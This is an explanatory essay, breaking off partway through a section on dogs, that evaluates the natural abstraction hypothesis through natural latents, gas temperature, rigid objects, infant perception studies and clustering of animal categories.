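# Which Everyday Categories Are Natural? The Evidence Under the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis

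## What makes a category natural, and how a claim of naturalness is checked

People sort the world into categories such as dogs and trees, hot things and cold things, cups and chairs. Philosophers have long disputed how far such categories follow divisions that exist anyway and how far people impose them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a recent position in that dispute that came out of artificial intelligence research. It holds that the physical world supports low-dimensional summaries (descriptions that need far fewer numbers than a full account would) and that a wide range of minds learn approximately the same ones. If it is right, most everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and a mind quite unlike a human one would still learn many of them.

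John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), developed the hypothesis, more recently with David Lorell. He came to it partly through a puzzle in biology. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions, yet their equations for the cell contain nothing that corresponds to a goal or a belief. Wentworth told Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, that he wanted a principled way to get from the low-level dynamics to the higher-level terms. The same need arises with neural networks, because the makers of a network have some hope of reading its internal states if they share concepts with it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, puts the field's workforce at one to ten full-time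 equivalents, and much of the literature consists of blog posts.

### A claim about the world and a claim about minds

In the interview, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts: many kinds of agents converge on roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use those abstractions, and the abstractions mostly consist of information that is relevant at a distance. The hypothesis mixes a claim about physics with a claim about learning, and the two need different evidence.

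The claim about the world is that most of the detail in any small region never affects anything far away. Noise wipes it out on the way, and a short summary captures what survives, as temperature does for a gas. In slides hosted by the Topos Institute, Wentworth argued that something like this must hold fairly often for science to work the way it does. That seems right, since a physicist who needed the position of every distant atom could predict nothing. But the success of physics is weak evidence that everyday categories such as cups or promises are natural.

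The claim about minds is that different learners find these summaries and organise their thinking around them. It could fail even if the claim about the world holds, because a good summary might exist that no creature's senses detect. Learners can also share a concept for reasons that have little to do with the world's structure, such as having the same eyes, the same upbringing or, for neural networks, the same training data. A convergent abstraction is a concept that different learners reach because they share pressures and environments, whether or not the world alone singles it out. Much of the argument over particular categories is about whether a concept that many minds share is also one that the world singles out.

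The hypothesis as a whole is hard to refute. Wentworth told Filan that it could hold even if some human concepts sometimes missed the natural boundaries, so one word that doesn't fit is weak evidence against it. The hypothesis is also vague about which minds it covers. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against it, summarises it as a prediction about "a wide variety of cognitive systems". When Filan asked which agents that includes, Wentworth answered that his mathematics did not yet cover the question. Claims about individual categories are easier to state precisely and test.

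### The argument from word learning

The main informal argument for the hypothesis starts from how quickly people learn words. Wentworth's 2024 post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes it by counting. A one-megabyte image consists of 8,000,000 bits, so there are 2^8000000 possible images. A rule for whether an image contains a dog assigns a yes or a no to each of them, so there are 2^(2^8000000) possible rules. Each labelled example supplies one bit and at best halves the number of remaining rules. A learner would therefore need about 2^8000000 examples, a number with about 2.4 million digits, to single out an arbitrary rule.

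People can mostly learn what a word like "dog" means after someone points at a dog and says the word between one and five times. Five yes-or-no labels are enough to choose among only 32 candidate meanings. Even with a generous allowance for what a child can infer from the speaker's choice of example, the labels provide almost none of the information needed to identify the meaning. Ambiguous cases change the exact numbers, but the conclusion still holds. Before hearing the word, the child must already have had a short list of things a word might plausibly mean, and the speaker must have had nearly the same list.

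The counting argument is very strong evidence that learners bring a short list of candidate meanings to a label, but it doesn't show where the list comes from. Wentworth attributes it to unsupervised learning, in which people notice statistical patterns in the world without labels, and notice the same patterns even though they have met different dogs. An innate stock of concepts, or innate habits of attention, would explain the speed equally well. Every child who learns "dog" from five examples has a human brain, so the argument doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Evolution may have shaped these innate habits to fit the world, but only the parts of it that mattered for the survival of one lineage of primates. The argument is therefore good evidence that humans converge on the same categories, but much weaker evidence that aliens or machines would.

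A commenter on the post added that by the time a child learns "dog" she has already learned about objects, animals, heads, eyes and legs, so she has only a few differences from other mammals left to learn. She may have learned some of those earlier concepts with the help of words. *Nameability Supports Rule-based Category Learning in Children and Adults* (2023) found that children and adults learn categories defined by a rule more easily when the features in the rule have easy names. Children who knew more of the hard-to-name colour words also did better on the categories that used hard-to-name features. These artificial rules are very different from a category like "dog", and the result doesn't refute the counting argument, but it does suggest some caution about the idea that concepts are complete before children acquire language.

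Judging whether a category is natural requires distinguishing words from concepts. A concept is a structure in a mind's model of the world, while a word is a label that can refer to different concepts in different contexts. Breeders, for example, may use "dog" to mean only a male. People can therefore share the same concepts but use a word differently, or use the same word for different concepts. Wentworth told Filan that when a word has no natural concept behind it, people who try to use it with each other keep getting confused, because nobody has quite the same thing in mind. He mentioned politics as an area where social pressure pushes words to be bad abstractions. Such confusion is a useful but rough sign, since it also occurs when a word could refer to either of two good concepts.

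*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a post in the same line of work, separates two problems. One is to describe the mental content a word refers to. The other is to say when two minds, each with its own content, can agree on what the word refers to. Counting the possible rules proves that people do agree somehow, but it doesn't describe the candidates on the short list. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to describe them.

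### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. Statisticians usually give examples like intelligence, which tests measure only by proxy. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to Wentworth and Lorell's approach, argues that "ball" is a latent variable too. Nobody sees balls in general, but people know approximate facts about them, such as that they are mostly round, fly as a unit when thrown, and bounce or roll on landing. People infer even one particular ball from patches of colour and pressure on the skin. The post acknowledges that treating minds as users of latent variables is an idealisation. It takes a probabilistic model to be a good description of how minds behave, without supposing that a brain contains tables of probabilities.

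Almost anything could serve as a latent variable in some model. Wentworth picks out the natural ones with two conditions, which he illustrates with an example. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She sends Bob a copy of the green lines, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines meet both conditions because they include everything the two pictures have in common and nothing that belongs to only one of them.

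The general definition starts from two parts of the world, X1 and X2, and a latent L. The latent is natural over those parts if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: I(X1; X2 | L) is close to zero. This quantity is the number of bits that one part still reveals about the other to someone who already knows L.
- Redundancy: H(L | X1) and H(L | X2) are both close to zero. These are the numbers of bits about L that someone still lacks after seeing only X1, or only X2.

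Two extreme cases show why the definition needs both mediation and redundancy. If L is the whole of Alice's picture, mediation holds because L includes the green lines, but redundancy fails because Bob's picture does not reveal Alice's purple ones. If L is a blank sheet, redundancy holds trivially because anyone can "recover" a blank sheet from either picture, but mediation fails because the sheet accounts for none of the resemblance. Mediation sets the least a latent can contain and redundancy sets the most, so a natural latent exists only when some L satisfies both.

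*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the exact condition for a natural latent to exist across two parts, X1 and X2. Some feature of X1 must always equal some feature of X2, and the parts must be independent once the value of that shared feature is known. Few real things satisfy this perfectly, so the approximate version matters in practice. With more than two parts, a weaker form of redundancy requires only that one can still work out the latent with any single part left out. That form suits collections in which one member may be very unusual.

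By this definition, Alice's green lines are a perfect natural latent over the two pictures, even though they are random scribbles that nobody needs a word for. So "natural" is short for "natural over these parts", and whether a natural latent deserves a place among everyday concepts depends on whether anybody has to deal with those parts.

### Three coin flips and a thousand

A biased coin shows how much depends on the choice of parts. Suppose nobody knows the coin's bias and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

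If the parts are three flips of a coin of unknown bias, the obvious latent is the bias. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds, but a single flip gives very little information about the bias, so redundancy fails. Wentworth's post rules out every other candidate. Redundancy requires that one can determine the latent from the first flip alone. A flip has two outcomes, so the latent must be either a constant or equivalent to the first flip. The first flip fails because the other flips don't determine it. After one head, the chance that another given flip is also a head is 2/3, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1. A constant fails because it explains none of the roughly 0.21 bits of information that the three flips share. Although that amount is small in absolute terms, it is all there is to explain, so an error has to be judged relative to the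 information the parts share.

If the coin is instead flipped 1,000 times, with the first 500 flips as one part and the last 500 as the other, mediation still holds. An estimate of the bias p from 500 flips has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/500), which is at most 0.022. Each half therefore gives the bias to within about 0.02, and the two halves nearly always agree to roughly that precision. At that precision, the bias is now a natural latent. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips, so four times as many flips would halve it.

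Wentworth and Lorell calculate the uncertainty in a similar example. Carol flips such a coin 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times and does the same. Someone who sees only the second batch still has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of even, where either side could come up more often. For other coins, the two batches almost always have the same median.

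Both versions use the same coin, but the second replaces single flips with large batches of flips. The dog example makes the same change, with random batches of dogs in place of individuals.

### Why a natural latent translates between minds

These two conditions matter because of a theorem, which *Why Care About Natural Latents?* introduces with an example. Alice thinks that a biased die generated a long list of numbers. Bob has fitted a large neural network to the same list. Their predictions agree, but nothing in Bob's network is labelled "bias". Suppose a researcher finds some activations in the network that account for all the statistical dependence between the first 100 numbers and the next 100. Alice can then be sure, without further checks, that those activations encode the bias of her die.

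The proof for the exact case is short. Let L be a latent that one can determine from either part alone, so that L = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with certainty, and let M be any latent such that X1 and X2 are independent given M. For simplicity, let L be discrete.

1. Fix a value m of M. Given m, the parts X1 and X2 are independent, and so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent as well.
2. Both of them equal L. For any value l, then, P(L = l | m) = P(f1(X1) = l | m) × P(f2(X2) = l | m) = P(L = l | m)².
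3. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Given m, L therefore takes a single value with certainty, which is to say that L is a function of M.

Intuitively, all the information that passes between the parts has to go through M, and L is present in both parts, so M must carry L. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural over the same parts, the proof applies in both directions, so each latent determines the other. The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In Carol's case, it guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her median.

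Conversely, Alice can guarantee that her latent will be a function of Bob's, whatever model he uses, only if she can determine her latent from either X1 or X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. This is because Bob might use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 trivially accounts for its own relation to X2, or he might use X2 for the same reason.

The theorem's most important assumption is that Alice and Bob agree on the predictive distribution, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X1 and X2. They must also divide the world into the same two parts, and Bob's model must contain something that mediates between those parts. They need not agree about anything else. But agreement on predictions is a strong assumption when the two agents belong to different species or to societies with different experience, and the theorem's guarantee does not hold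 without it.

The theorem shows that L is somewhere in Bob's model, perhaps mixed with many other things, but not that Bob thinks in terms of L or would have a word for it. For that further step, Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition about the pressures on a mind. A mind with limited memory will tend to keep the smallest summary that still predicts, and a mind that has to work from partial evidence will tend to track whatever it can recover from any part. A natural latent meets both descriptions. This argument is plausible but is not a proof, and in the AXRP interview Wentworth described a counterexample to any simple version of it. A system could encrypt all its inputs, decrypt on the way out, behave optimally, and hold only noise in the middle. He concluded that the pull towards natural abstractions must come from some mixture of robustness and how easily learning finds a solution. The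 claim about minds therefore remains mostly empirical.

The theorem also does not apply straightforwardly to the concepts people actually use. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that concepts like cars, trees, rolling and orangeness will probably require several latents in combination, each natural given the others. When Wentworth spoke to Filan in 2022, the framework did not cover mathematical concepts at all. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes the literature for having too few worked examples and tying the mathematics to them too loosely. The criticism is fair, because although one can compute the errors in bits for a coin, the claim that an everyday category is a natural latent usually rests on a judgement that the two conditions look roughly satisfied.

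### Clusters, and whether the definition is circular

Clusters connect latents to everyday categories. A cluster is a group of things that resemble one another across many properties at once. If each thing is a point in a space with one axis for every property, such as weight, number of legs or the sound it makes, then things of the same kind form a dense cloud. Defining a word by its cluster avoids an old problem with definitions, which is that no list of requirements fits every member of a category, since some dogs have three legs and some cars have no wheels. A cloud can have an exact centre and spread even if nobody can say where it ends. On Wentworth's account, those statistics define the word without any need for a boundary.

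A cluster involves two kinds of natural latent. The first is whether a thing belongs to the cluster, which is a latent over that thing's own properties. One can usually infer membership from several different subsets of those properties, and knowing it removes many of the correlations between them. The second is the cluster's statistics, which are a latent over its members because any large batch of members gives about the same estimate.

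One objection is that this is circular, since which things count as dogs depends on the statistics of the dog cluster, and those statistics depend on which things count as dogs. Wentworth replied, in the comments on his 2024 post, that two quantities can be defined in terms of each other and still have a unique solution. If x = 2y and y = x − 3, the only solution is x = 6 and y = 3. A viciously circular definition is instead like x = 2y and y = x/2, where the second equation repeats the first and any value of x works.

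Clustering behaves like the second pair. Cluster membership and cluster statistics depend on each other, but the data still determine both. For example, suppose six sticks measure 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13 centimetres, and a standard procedure sorts them into two clusters. It assigns each stick to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average length of its sticks, and repeats. If the centres start at 1 and 2, which is a poor guess, the first round puts the shortest stick in one cluster and the other five in the second, and the centres move to 1 and 8.2. In the next round, the sticks of 2 and 3 centimetres join the shortest one, and the centres move to 2 and 12. After that nothing changes. Starting the centres at 12 and 13 leads to the same result.

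The objects do not always determine a single grouping. If the same six sticks are divided into three clusters, at least four different groupings are stable, including one that splits off the 1 and one that splits off the 13. Wentworth accepts this. He expects a small, discrete set of solutions and compares choosing among them to taking books off a shelf that the environment has stocked. Two minds could therefore group the same things differently and both follow real structure. That concession is reasonable, but it lets defenders of the hypothesis explain disagreements between cultures as choices among stable solutions. Such an explanation needs evidence beyond the disagreement itself, such as a demonstration that each rival grouping is stable.

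The commenter who raised the circularity objection also pointed out a problem that the equations do not solve. To cluster dogs by fur, bark and genome, one must already know to look at those properties rather than at endlessly many others. Wentworth agreed that choosing the properties is a separate problem. He answered that the clusters worth having are robust, meaning that they come out much the same whichever broad set of properties one uses. This answer is incomplete in principle, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a broad set, but it gives a practical test. One can cluster the same things by appearance, then by ancestry, then by use, and see whether the groups match. They match for some everyday categories but clearly differ for others.

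### Three kinds of evidence

A claim that a category is natural should therefore begin by naming the parts. Wentworth's post then reduces the check to two questions about the world: are the parts roughly independent given the candidate category, and can one estimate the candidate reasonably well from any one part or typical subset of parts? Whether other minds have the category is a further question. Three kinds of evidence bear on the claim as a whole.

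A formal argument can establish that a latent is natural within a model. The theorem then guarantees that agents who share the model's predictions can translate the latent between them. This kind of argument works best where the model is known to be good, as in parts of physics. It cannot show that the model fits a messier domain, or that any real creature has learned the latent.

Researchers can compare cultures to test whether people who speak unrelated languages arrive at the same categories. If the cultures had little contact, agreement makes it unlikely that one tradition invented the category and passed it on. But because all the people compared are human, agreement might reflect shared eyesight and needs as easily as the structure of the world. Disagreement is in some ways more informative, because if peoples with the same biology and similar surroundings divide a domain differently,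 those factors don't force a single division, though they may still limit the options. Researchers also have to show that the peoples' concepts differ, since dictionaries record only words.

Comparing trained networks brings in learners without human bodies or needs, so this is the evidence that could in principle extend beyond our own species. Its weakness is the training data. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that latents belong to an environment and that language models have mostly observed text that people wrote, so human categories were already part of what they learned from. A match between a network and people is the strongest evidence when the network learned from unlabelled recordings of the world, and weak evidence when the data named the category outright. Even then, being able to read "dog" off a network's activations shows only that the information is present,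 as the bias was in Bob's model. To test whether the network relies on that information as a unit, researchers need a separate experiment in which they alter those activations and observe what the network does.

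## Temperature and solid objects

The strongest formal case for a natural category comes from gases. Physicists model a gas as a vast number of tiny hard balls that fly around a box and bounce off one another. Nobody could track every ball, but soon only three numbers (the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box) are useful for predicting what the gas will do. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of the research, uses the gas as its model of a "territory-first" argument, which is based on the physical system, with little reference to the minds that observe it.

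### How collisions destroy detail

If an observer is slightly wrong about where two molecules touch, the predicted direction of the rebound is off by an angle roughly equal to the error divided by the molecule's diameter. By the time the molecule hits another one, that small angle has produced a much larger error in position. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, estimated this growth for air. A molecule is about 3 × 10^-10 metres across and travels about 10^-7 metres between collisions, so each collision multiplies the error by around 300. Each molecule collides about five billion times a second.

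Givental also tried a much more cautious factor of 10 per collision. Even then, an error of 10^-35 metres, a scale below which physicists doubt that length has any meaning, grows to the size of a molecule in 25 collisions and to everyday size in 35, which takes less than a hundred-millionth of a second. At this rate, a measurement a thousand times more precise delays the failure of the prediction by only three collisions. Pinball shows the same effect at a visible scale. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces.

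Energy escapes this. Two molecules that collide divide their energy differently afterwards, but the total stays the same, so an observer who is wrong by 1% about the energy of an isolated gas is still wrong by 1% an hour later. The number of molecules and the volume don't change either. (The total momentum does, because the walls keep pushing back.)

Strictly speaking, the lost information still exists. *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, a short note on the same example, describes the process in terms of decimal places. As the balls bounce, their large-scale behaviour comes to depend on later and later digits of their starting positions, which no observer knows. The observer's initial knowledge becomes knowledge of how the early and late digits of the new positions are related, which doesn't help predict the early digits alone.

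The note compares this with a rule that assigns a random yes or no to every string of a million bits. Someone who knows the whole rule and all but 50 input bits still has less than 10^-15 bits of information about the answer. Nearly all possible rules behave this way. Quantities like energy, which small unknowns barely affect, are rare, and the note suggests that natural concepts may mostly be such exceptions.

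Both the note and Wentworth's update conclude that even a superintelligence would have to predict the gas from the same few numbers as a human physicist. This is true for any observer with limited precision, but not for one with perfect knowledge, because in classical mechanics the exact state of the gas at one moment fixes its exact state at every later moment. Energy leaves almost everything about the later state unexplained, so for an observer with perfect knowledge it would not mediate between the two states.

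Quantum mechanics probably closes this gap, since it limits how precisely a molecule can have both a position and a momentum. Givental argues from this limit that a molecule's exact path is physically meaningless, not merely unknown. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion with a slightly different formula. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, where l is the distance between collisions and r is the radius of a molecule. With Givental's figures, this factor is about 1,300.

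Collisions alone also can't explain why gas particles are statistically independent. They create correlations between the molecules that collide, and *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) calls it "completely wrong" to derive independence from the dynamics. The argument also requires that the gas start in an ordinary state, not one arranged so that the fine details later line up. This assumption is very safe for air in a room, but it doesn't follow from the laws of motion.

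### Energy across time and across space

With those qualifications, the total energy of an isolated gas meets both conditions for a natural latent when the parts are the gas's states at two well-separated moments. Redundancy holds because adding up the molecules' energies at either moment gives the same total. Mediation holds because, once someone knows the total, a realistic measurement of the earlier state doesn't improve a prediction of the later one.

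Now take the parts to be small, well-separated regions of the gas at a single moment. Each region has to reveal the energy of the whole, which it does through its temperature, and the accuracy depends on how many molecules it contains. The calculation is short:

1. N molecules of a simple gas have an average energy of 3NkT/2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Their heat capacity C, the energy needed to warm them by one degree, is therefore 3Nk/2.
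2. An estimate of the temperature from their energy has a variance of kT²/C.
3. Dividing by T² and taking the square root gives a relative error of √(2/(3N)).

For a million molecules, the error in the estimated temperature is 0.08%, or about a quarter of a degree at room temperature. A cube of air a third of a micrometre wide contains that many molecules, based on Givental's figure for their spacing. A cubic millimetre gives the temperature to within a few parts in a billion. For six molecules the error is 33%, so a handful of molecules fails the redundancy condition much as a single coin flip does. Zhang, Fei and Wang (2025) proved in *Optimal Estimation of Temperature in Finite-sized System* that no unbiased estimate from a single measurement of the energy can have a smaller error.

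Physicists have disagreed about what the variance in step 2 means. Some think the temperature itself fluctuates. Charles Kittel objected that temperature is a fixed parameter in the theory and so cannot fluctuate. Falcioni, Villamaina and colleagues (2011), in *Estimate of temperature and its uncertainty in small systems*, follow the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot in reading the variance as the uncertainty of an estimate. On that reading, temperature is an ordinary latent variable. They also point out that one can estimate a heat source's temperature to any accuracy from even a very small system in contact with it, by measuring the system's energy enough times and waiting long enough between measurements. A few molecules are therefore a good part when measured over a long time, though a poor one at a single instant.

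Mediation across space is approximate too. In an isolated gas with a fixed total energy, if one region has more than its share, the others have less. If the regions are the two halves of the box, the total and the energy of one half determine the energy of the other, so mediation fails completely. If each region contains a thousandth of the gas, the correlation between the energies of any two is only about −0.001. Falcioni and colleagues note that the regions of an isolated system can be treated as independent when there are many of them. The regions must therefore be large compared with a molecule and small compared with the whole gas, which allows a wide range of sizes in a roomful of air.

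### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth generalises the gas argument with his Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player hears only the previous one, so no player can know more about the original message than the player before. The amount of information left can never rise, and it can't fall below zero, so it must settle towards some level. Once it has nearly settled, each further whisper loses almost nothing, so any information that survives a very long line must pass through the later whispers almost perfectly.

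For example, if the message is a single yes or no and each player gets it wrong 1% of the time, the second player has about 0.92 of the original 1 bit of information. After 100 players, only about 0.013 bits remain. But if every player repeats the length of the message exactly, the length survives however long the line is.

*The Telephone Theorem*, the post that sets out the result, applies it to physical systems by treating layers of the world as the players in a game of telephone. For a toaster measured from across the room, the layers are successive shells of air. For an isolated gas, they are its states at successive moments. In the exact case, two successive layers carry the same information about the source only if some feature of one layer always equals some feature of the next. Energy is such a feature in the gas.

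The post also describes a "big loophole". Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. The average length changes less with each stage because more independent errors cancel out, and in the long run it is as informative as one piece cut directly from the original. An average of many noisy copies can therefore carry information a long way even though no single copy is reliable. Wentworth suspected that every exception works roughly like this but had no proof.

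A review posted under *The Telephone Theorem* called the mathematics "pretty tautological", which is partly fair. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* restates the core of the theorem for a chain of three variables. The second and third contain equal information about the first exactly when, for any two of their values that can occur together, each value gives the same probabilities for the first. This is correct, but it doesn't help anyone find the conserved feature, and physicists knew that energy is conserved long before the theorem. The reviewer also noticed that the theorem is about what information from one fixed source survives on the way to distant observers, which is narrower than the claim that a nearby object has one summary good for predicting everything far away.

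The theorem still implies that a concept useful for prediction over long distances or times can't rest on information that is lost a little at every step. This makes it a good way to filter candidate categories, though it does little to help discover them. Wentworth admits in his update that there is a related gap, since natural latents may pick out the variables in the gas law but don't yet yield the law.

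### Changing the parts changes the answer

For an isolated gas in a box of known size, energy alone can serve as the natural latent. But a piston can compress its gas, heat can flow through the walls, and gas can leak in or out, so an observer can learn about the temperature, pressure and density (molecules per unit volume) elsewhere in the piston from a small region. Any two of these can serve as the natural latent because, by the ideal gas law, pressure is proportional to density times temperature, so two determine the third. All three can change from minute to minute, so they are natural across regions of the gas at one moment, but not across different moments.

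When two pistons are connected, which quantities are natural over the pair depends on the connection. Suppose they push against each other through a movable insulating wall, with one gas at 300 kelvin and the other at 600 kelvin but half as dense. The pressures are equal, so the wall stays still. From measurements in the first piston, we can infer the pressure in the second but not its temperature. Only pressure is therefore natural over the pair, although pressure and temperature are natural together within each piston. If the pistons instead touch through a fixed wall that conducts heat, they settle to the same temperature but can have different pressures, so only temperature is natural over the pair.

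These variants are good evidence for the framework because it gives a definite and correct answer in each case. They also show why anyone who calls a variable natural has to specify which parts of the system they mean, since two observers studying differently connected pistons could find different shared variables and both be right.

Freezing is a more drastic case, because it changes which quantities the parts share as well as their values. In a gas, knowing the position of a molecule in one corner doesn't help predict the position of a molecule in another. Once the gas has become a rigid solid, the location and orientation of the whole can be inferred from a small piece, and the shape persists from one moment to the next. Position, orientation and shape have become natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell define a phase change as a change in the set of variables that are natural.

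They also say that temperature and pressure presumably stop being a natural latent when the gas freezes. That seems too strong for temperature. A block of ice left in a freezer overnight has the same temperature throughout, and you can find that temperature by measuring any reasonably large piece. In the solid, though, temperature no longer accounts for everything the pieces have in common.

A standard model of magnets shows the same thing more simply. It consists of a large grid of tiny magnets, each of which points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant patches of the grid are independent, so they share no information for a latent to summarise. When it is strong enough, most of the magnets point the same way, and the majority direction becomes a natural latent that can be worked out from any large patch. Gradually strengthening the tendency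 therefore produces a new variable.

### One chair

Rigid bodies may be the most familiar natural latents. Some readers complain that the framework lumps individual objects and kinds together, so the example here is a single wooden chair, not "chair" as a kind of furniture. The parts are pieces of the chair at one moment, and the candidate latent is its position and orientation, six numbers in all. Someone who knows the chair's shape can work out where the seat and back are from one leg. If an observer locates both ends of a five-centimetre piece of leg to within a tenth of a millimetre, the leg's tilt is known accurately enough to place a point one metre along the same line to within about three millimetres. A single atom would give a position but no orientation, so here too the parts have to be reasonably large.

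Mediation also holds approximately, because the pieces jiggle mostly independently of one another. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* gives the example of a gear. Given the gear's overall rotation, small vibrations in one part of the metal are independent of those far away.

A second latent connects the chair to itself over time. Its geometry, meaning the sizes of its pieces and how they fit together, is the same on Monday and on Friday, and an observer can learn it on either day. In a simple model in which people move the chair around freely, once an observer knows the geometry, the chair's position on Monday doesn't help to predict its position on Friday. Real chairs tend to stay in the same room, so the latent has to include the room as well as the geometry to capture everything the two days share. Burning the chair destroys the object and both latents.

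*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a critical post, explains solid objects differently. An exact description of an apple would need about 10^25 numbers, but its position, its motion and a few other quantities usually suffice. Any mind with limited resources benefits from the shorter description, so the post predicts that brains, video codecs and networks trained on images will all come to represent bodies in space. It counts solid objects as a convergent abstraction, but not necessarily a natural one. The two accounts are hard to separate for solid objects, because the shorter description works only if the pieces of an apple really do move together.

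The same post observes that human models of the world centre on scales of about one metre, one second and one kilogram. A creature the size of a molecule would have little use for the concepts of apple or temperature. This fits the earlier point about parts, and it means we should expect only minds that deal with the world at roughly our scale to share the concept of a solid object.

### What infants and chicks expect of objects

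Developmental psychologists have studied whether minds use these latents by testing infants too young to talk. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod that moved back and forth behind a block, with only its two ends visible. Once the infants grew bored, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that they had taken the visible ends for one object and found the gap new. They had no such preference when the rod had stayed still behind the block. The important cue was that the ends moved together, as the pieces of a rigid body do because they share a position and orientation.

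Later work complicated the idea that infants are born with this ability. Alan Slater and colleagues found in 1990 that newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin then found that two-month-olds behaved like the older infants if the block hid less of the rod. In 2006, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues got the same result with newborns by replacing the smooth motion with jerky motion, which newborns can detect. These findings suggest that very young infants have more trouble seeing the cue than using it, though looking times are an indirect measure and could have other explanations.

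Chicks provide evidence from a lineage that separated from ours more than 300 million years ago. A newly hatched chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it sees and tries to stay near it. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara reported in 1995 that chicks raised with a partly covered triangle later approached a complete triangle rather than a broken one. The chicks had very little experience to learn from, so evolution may have supplied the expectation that a partly hidden object continues behind its cover. That would still be a kind of convergence on the world's structure, but birds and humans inherited eyes and a brain from a common ancestor, so the chicks don't show what a mind without that inheritance would do.

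Gavin Huntley-Fenner, Susan Carey and Andrea Solimando tested the boundary of the category by showing eight-month-olds either real sand being poured behind screens or solid objects that looked like piles of sand being lowered behind them. When the screens were removed, the infants reacted to a wrong number of solid objects but not to a wrong number of sand piles. The objects and the piles looked alike, so the infants were probably responding to how they had moved. This fits the theory well, because the pieces of a solid object share a position and orientation and the grains of a poured pile do not.

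### Where the argument weakens

A heap of sand has some natural latents, such as the colour and size of its grains, which any handful reveals. But an observer can infer little about where the other grains are from the positions of a few, and pushing one side of the heap doesn't move the far side. Clouds fit the argument for solid objects even less well, because they also lack a lasting shape, and where a cloud ends depends on how much mist an observer counts as cloud. A river fits better over time than at any one moment. Its bed keeps roughly the same course for years, but its water constantly changes and never moves as a unit. People talk about heaps, clouds and rivers without any trouble, so a word can be useful even when the argument applies to only part of what it describes.

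Rigidity is only an approximation. Givental describes his desk as a rigid body, then points out that knocking on it sends waves through the wood and that at a small enough scale it is a lattice of atoms. During the knock, the vibration at one end helps to predict the vibration at the other, so position and orientation no longer mediate between the two ends. Heat has the same effect in a chair with one leg near a fire. Wentworth and Lorell answer that position and orientation are natural given the sound and the temperature. That is legitimate, but someone has to choose what to take as given, and a defender who can choose after a category fails could rescue many bad categories this way.

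Equilibrium matters just as much, because in a room with a radiator on one side and an open window on the other, you can't tell the temperature by the radiator from the air near the window. Information that isn't in the conserved totals also disappears at different speeds. The path of one molecule becomes unpredictable in a hundred-millionth of a second, but a draught or a smoke ring can last for seconds or minutes because it involves vast numbers of molecules moving together. Many everyday words refer to patterns like these, which aren't conserved but last long enough to be useful.

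Some systems lose almost no information over time. Givental notes that in integrable systems, such as a single planet orbiting a star, uncertainty grows only in proportion to time, so they can stay predictable for longer than the age of the universe. The planet's present position remains a good guide to its future one, so the summary worth keeping includes much more than the energy.

Even for temperature, the claim about minds is weaker than the claim about the world. After a night outside, a metal railing and a wooden bench are the same temperature, but the railing feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. The everyday sense of "hot" and "cold" mixes an object's temperature with how quickly it exchanges heat with skin, and people needed thermometers to separate the two.

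## Dogs and other species

Physicists can calculate how accurately a small region of gas can be used to estimate the temperature of the whole, but nobody has comparable equations for dogs. The argument that "dog" is a natural category rests on looser assumptions about what dogs have in common, so evidence about how people classify animals matters more than it does for temperature.

### From one dog to a thousand

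The obvious choice of latent is the set of general properties of dogs, such as their usual number of legs, their range of sizes and the typical sequence of their genes. Wentworth takes the parts to be large sets of dogs, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 in each, picked at random without sorting by breed and with no dog in more than one set. If each part were a single dog, redundancy would fail, as it did for three coin flips, because one dog doesn't provide enough information to determine these properties. It may have lost a leg, and even if it has four, that doesn't show that four is usual for dogs.

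Redundancy then holds approximately. Suppose 1% of dogs are missing a leg. The share in a random set of 1,000 dogs will typically be within about √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or 0.3 percentage points, of the true share. In a set of 10,000, it will be within about 0.1 points. Anyone who examines either set will conclude that dogs nearly always have four legs, and the same reasoning applies to their average weight or the frequency of a gene. It works because no dog is extreme enough to distort an average. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post pointed out that averages are much less reliable for wealth or earthquakes, where a few huge cases make up most of the total and two samples of realistic size can give very different answers.

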